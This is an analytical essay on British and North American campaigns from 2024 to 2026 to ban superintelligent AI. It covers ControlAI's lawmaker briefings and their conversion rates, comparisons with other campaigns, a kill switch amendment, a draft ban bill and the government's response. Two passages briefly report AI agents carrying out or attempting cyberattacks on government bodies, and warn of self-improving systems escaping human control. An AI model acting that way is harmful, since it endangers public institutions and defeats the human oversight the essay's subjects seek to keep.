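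An American bill for a moratorium gives some support to Leicht's worry. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the bill never defines "safe" or "effective". It uses export controls to try to keep AI development from moving abroad, but does not discuss how to reach an international treaty. The article calls safety advocates a very junior partner in the coalition against AI, and quotes Leicht's observation that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies. The bill had virtually no chance of passing, so the coalition had little to lose by asking for more, and the text shows what it chose to ask for. The lack of a plan for a treaty is serious for The Compendium's authors, because they think a national ban must lead to one.

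A broad coalition may also end up on one side of politics. A reader of Transformer's earlier article warned that its strategies could make stopping the AI race a left-wing cause, which would not persuade a right-wing administration. The reader thought mass unemployment and extinction would alarm the populist right if campaigners described them in the terms that group uses. The defender of tailored messages had given The Compendium's authors the same advice in 2024.

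## What happened when lawmakers were briefed, 2024 to 2026

ControlAI was already making the case against AGI to British lawmakers while readers debated how to word it. In 2025 the group turned this work into a strategy that anyone could copy, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Supporters first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public stance.

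ControlAI's plan rests on the same belief as The Compendium's closing appeal, that democracies will act once enough of their people understand the danger. The main difference is that Leahy asked volunteers for an hour or two a week, whereas ControlAI pays about three full-time advisers to brief British politicians. ControlAI also runs local chapters for citizens who want to do more than use its letter-writing tool. Its plan is easier to assess than The Compendium's advice because ControlAI asks each politician to sign a campaign statement, and the signatures can be counted.

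### Ignorance or disagreement

In his February 2026 essay, Alfour divided political work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and giving them something to do. He wrote that ControlAI skips the persuading because people already care about staying alive. The "Spectre" of his title is the AI safety community's habit of finding clever reasons to do anything except tell politicians plainly about extinction. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not handle such plain talk. Alfour answered that the group had briefed over 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had supported its campaign.

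Support grew quickly. In a pilot of less than three months, ControlAI won over 20 parliamentarians, more than one in three of those it briefed, so it probably held no more than about 60 briefings. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters and had held more than 160 meetings, according to a study on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Thirty-two of the supporters sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, were supporters.

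Dividing 125 supporters by 160 meetings gives 78%, but this overstates how often a briefing persuades a politician, because some signed by email or before their meeting began. Excluding them, the rate was about 48.5%. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 supporters, so about 45 of the 125 probably signed some other way.

Even 48.5% is high for a request from strangers to endorse a statement about human extinction, and the experts who expected politicians to refuse were wrong about this group. But the rate leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation, and those who accepted were probably unusually open to the subject, like the politicians Leahy met. The half who heard the case and did not sign are also some evidence against Alfour's view that persuasion is the easy part, although some of them may have agreed but disliked signing things.

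Alfour's readers asked how much a signature meant. One counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters and looked up five at random. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. The reader also found that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion on the dangers of AI chatbots, and concluded that getting 35 MPs to sign something critical of AI was not very hard.

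Another reader distinguished fake political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that stops people making a lot of money. Information might be enough for the first kind, but the second would require politicians to accept the worldview behind the law. A defender of the campaign replied that the goal was a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. Critics can fairly judge the campaign by whether the people who signed go on to do harder things.

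Lake's speech drew on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour had criticised people who work on such tests instead of telling politicians about extinction, but Lake needed Apollo's results to make his case.

In January 2026, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that people still debate what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ignorance may well explain why a backbencher never raises the subject, but it does not explain the doubts of a minister who could draw on the AI Security Institute, the government's own body for testing advanced AI.

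### What citizens' messages added

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 supporters in 16 months was impressive. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which ranged from Greenpeace's door-knocking for climate voters to a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge for local councillors. For each one they looked at how fast it recruited, how many staff it had, and which of six advantages it began with, such as founders with parliamentary connections or celebrity support. ControlAI had none of the six, and every other campaign had at least one. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient of the nine, and that donors should give it more money.

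Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed this and published their figures, so readers can check the ranking. These are the rates for ControlAI and the three most useful comparisons:

| Campaign | Main method | Supporters per year | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Staff briefings | 94 | about 35 | about 3 |
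| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Pressure from constituents | 45 | 35 | 1–2 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | Mass letter-writing | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs, who decide most of what becomes law, the two campaigns recruited at the same rate, and the People's Pledge recruited more than twice as fast as either. Zero Hour's one or two parliamentary staff brought in between 22 and 45 supporters each per year, so they may have been more efficient than ControlAI's three, who brought in about 31 each. The study calculates ControlAI's rate of 94 supporters a year from December 2024, but ControlAI says it began systematically briefing lawmakers in November 2024. Counting from November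 would lower the rate to about 88.

It is still a good result for a small group with a strange message. The comparison campaigns were all well known and fairly successful, and Parliament was familiar with climate change and Europe long before those campaigns started. The method also seems to work abroad, at least for getting meetings. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, which led to several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period.

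Emails from citizens won over few of the British supporters. ControlAI's mailing list has over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. According to the study, these emails brought in about 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

The emails won few supporters but took very little time. At one to three minutes each, volunteers spent about 170 to 500 hours on them, or 17 to 100 hours per supporter. Three advisers working full time for 16 months would put in roughly 6,500 hours, or about 55 hours for each of the remaining supporters. An hour of a volunteer's time may therefore have achieved about as much as an hour of an adviser's.

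This comparison leaves out the staff time spent on the contact tool and the mailing list. It also relies on an estimate of 5 to 10 supporters that nobody has tested against a comparison group. ControlAI could get a better estimate by randomly choosing half of the MPs it has not yet approached, asking constituents to write only to that half, and comparing how many MPs in each half sign.

The better evidence for public pressure comes from the older campaigns. Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs for the Big Ask and formed a coalition of more than 100 organisations. 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion supporting the campaign's demand. Signing such a motion commits an MP to little, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began and Parliament passed it in 2008. The People's Pledge, which also organised the public, contributed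 to the referendum on the EU. lgonza and the co-author accept that briefings may be a good way to recruit the first supporters but not the best way to change the law.

Both campaigns drew on opinions people already held. Most people accepted climate change by 2005, and a poll found 61% support for a referendum on Europe before the People's Pledge began. The Compendium asks citizens to write letters about a danger that most of their neighbours do not yet worry about, so the letter-writers would have to create public demand for action as well as express it.

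### From a signature to a ban

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It notes that prominent scientists and company heads want the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not call for a ban, so a politician who only wants safety tests or licences could sincerely sign it.

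Some supporters of the statement soon raised the issue in the House of Lords. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had signed the statement, opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One of Alfour's critics was unimpressed by the debates because the Lords has little power and discusses several subjects every working day.

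In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that it would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment. Such a power might be useful, but it would not halt AGI development, because companies could keep building more powerful systems until an emergency occurred.

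Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written it with a parliamentary lawyer's help. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

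The draft would also stop developers well before they reached that point. It would make it an offence to deliberately make AI significantly better at cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology without human direction, or to intentionally work on automating AI research. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order its models destroyed.

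This is a halt in The Compendium's sense, at least within Britain. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so the bill would also require the government to seek an international ban. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic law as a first step towards that ban.

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers. Besides Sobel's own supporters in government circles, Stan names five signatories. Four of them, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, had also signed the mild statement, according to ControlAI's list. At least some politicians therefore moved from a vague commitment to a specific one, as the campaign's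 defender had hoped.

The bill had little chance of becoming law because Sobel had introduced it as a private member's bill, one that comes from an individual member and not from the government. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them and the government seldom backs them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that MPs often use them to draw attention to a subject.

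Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on 19 November, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) calls the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs had not debated Sobel's bill there on the 13th. Lake planned to call for binding rules and restrictions on runaway machine intelligence. The one MP whom Alfour's critic had found speaking about superintelligence was still working on the issue nine months later.

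Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that the campaign for a ban had reached American politics too. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, was expected to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act within weeks. Out-Law thought the bill was unlikely to get far, because the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI development and Republicans controlled Congress.

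### A resignation and a change of tone

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Coxon believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, credits the resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. An ordinary constituent's letter could hardly attract that much attention, because much of the force of Coxon's warning came from having worked at Anthropic.

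The new attention came partly from the resignation and partly from cyberattacks that AI agents from American companies had carried out or attempted on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Before his debate, Lake cited both the hacking and a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic. ControlAI's earlier work probably helped politicians act on the attention, since by then it had a bill ready and dozens of lawmakers knew the argument.

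Ministers still refused to support the ban, but Figueiredo reported that they were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan said at Labour's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. Technology lawyer John Buyers told Breese's publication partner that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without permission, but that is not the same as a ban on training.

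In October, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) announced stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this kind of preparation left ten large gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI system. Sobel's kill switch would have helped to fill that gap. One of the committee's eleven members, Chris Bloore, had signed ControlAI's statement, but the report's main proposals were legal duties on developers and an international convention on safety.

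Burnham's position changed on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that he wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that systems able to improve themselves without human direction were bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point. He proposed using Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. The lawmakers who wrote to him in September had also wanted him to use the G20, but to seek a ban. His compact would let companies continue towards superintelligence if they could show that people remained in control.

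Burnham told MPs that the change had come from the AI Security Institute and from conversations with the leading AI companies and other world leaders, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May 2026, and its campaign may have made the subject easier for Burnham to raise, but ControlAI worked mostly with backbenchers. lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

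The institute had written to Burnham the day before he spoke. It was highly uncertain but believed that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. Alfour had wanted AI policy organisations to spend their time telling politicians about extinction, but the warning Burnham read aloud came from the institute, which mainly tests AI models.
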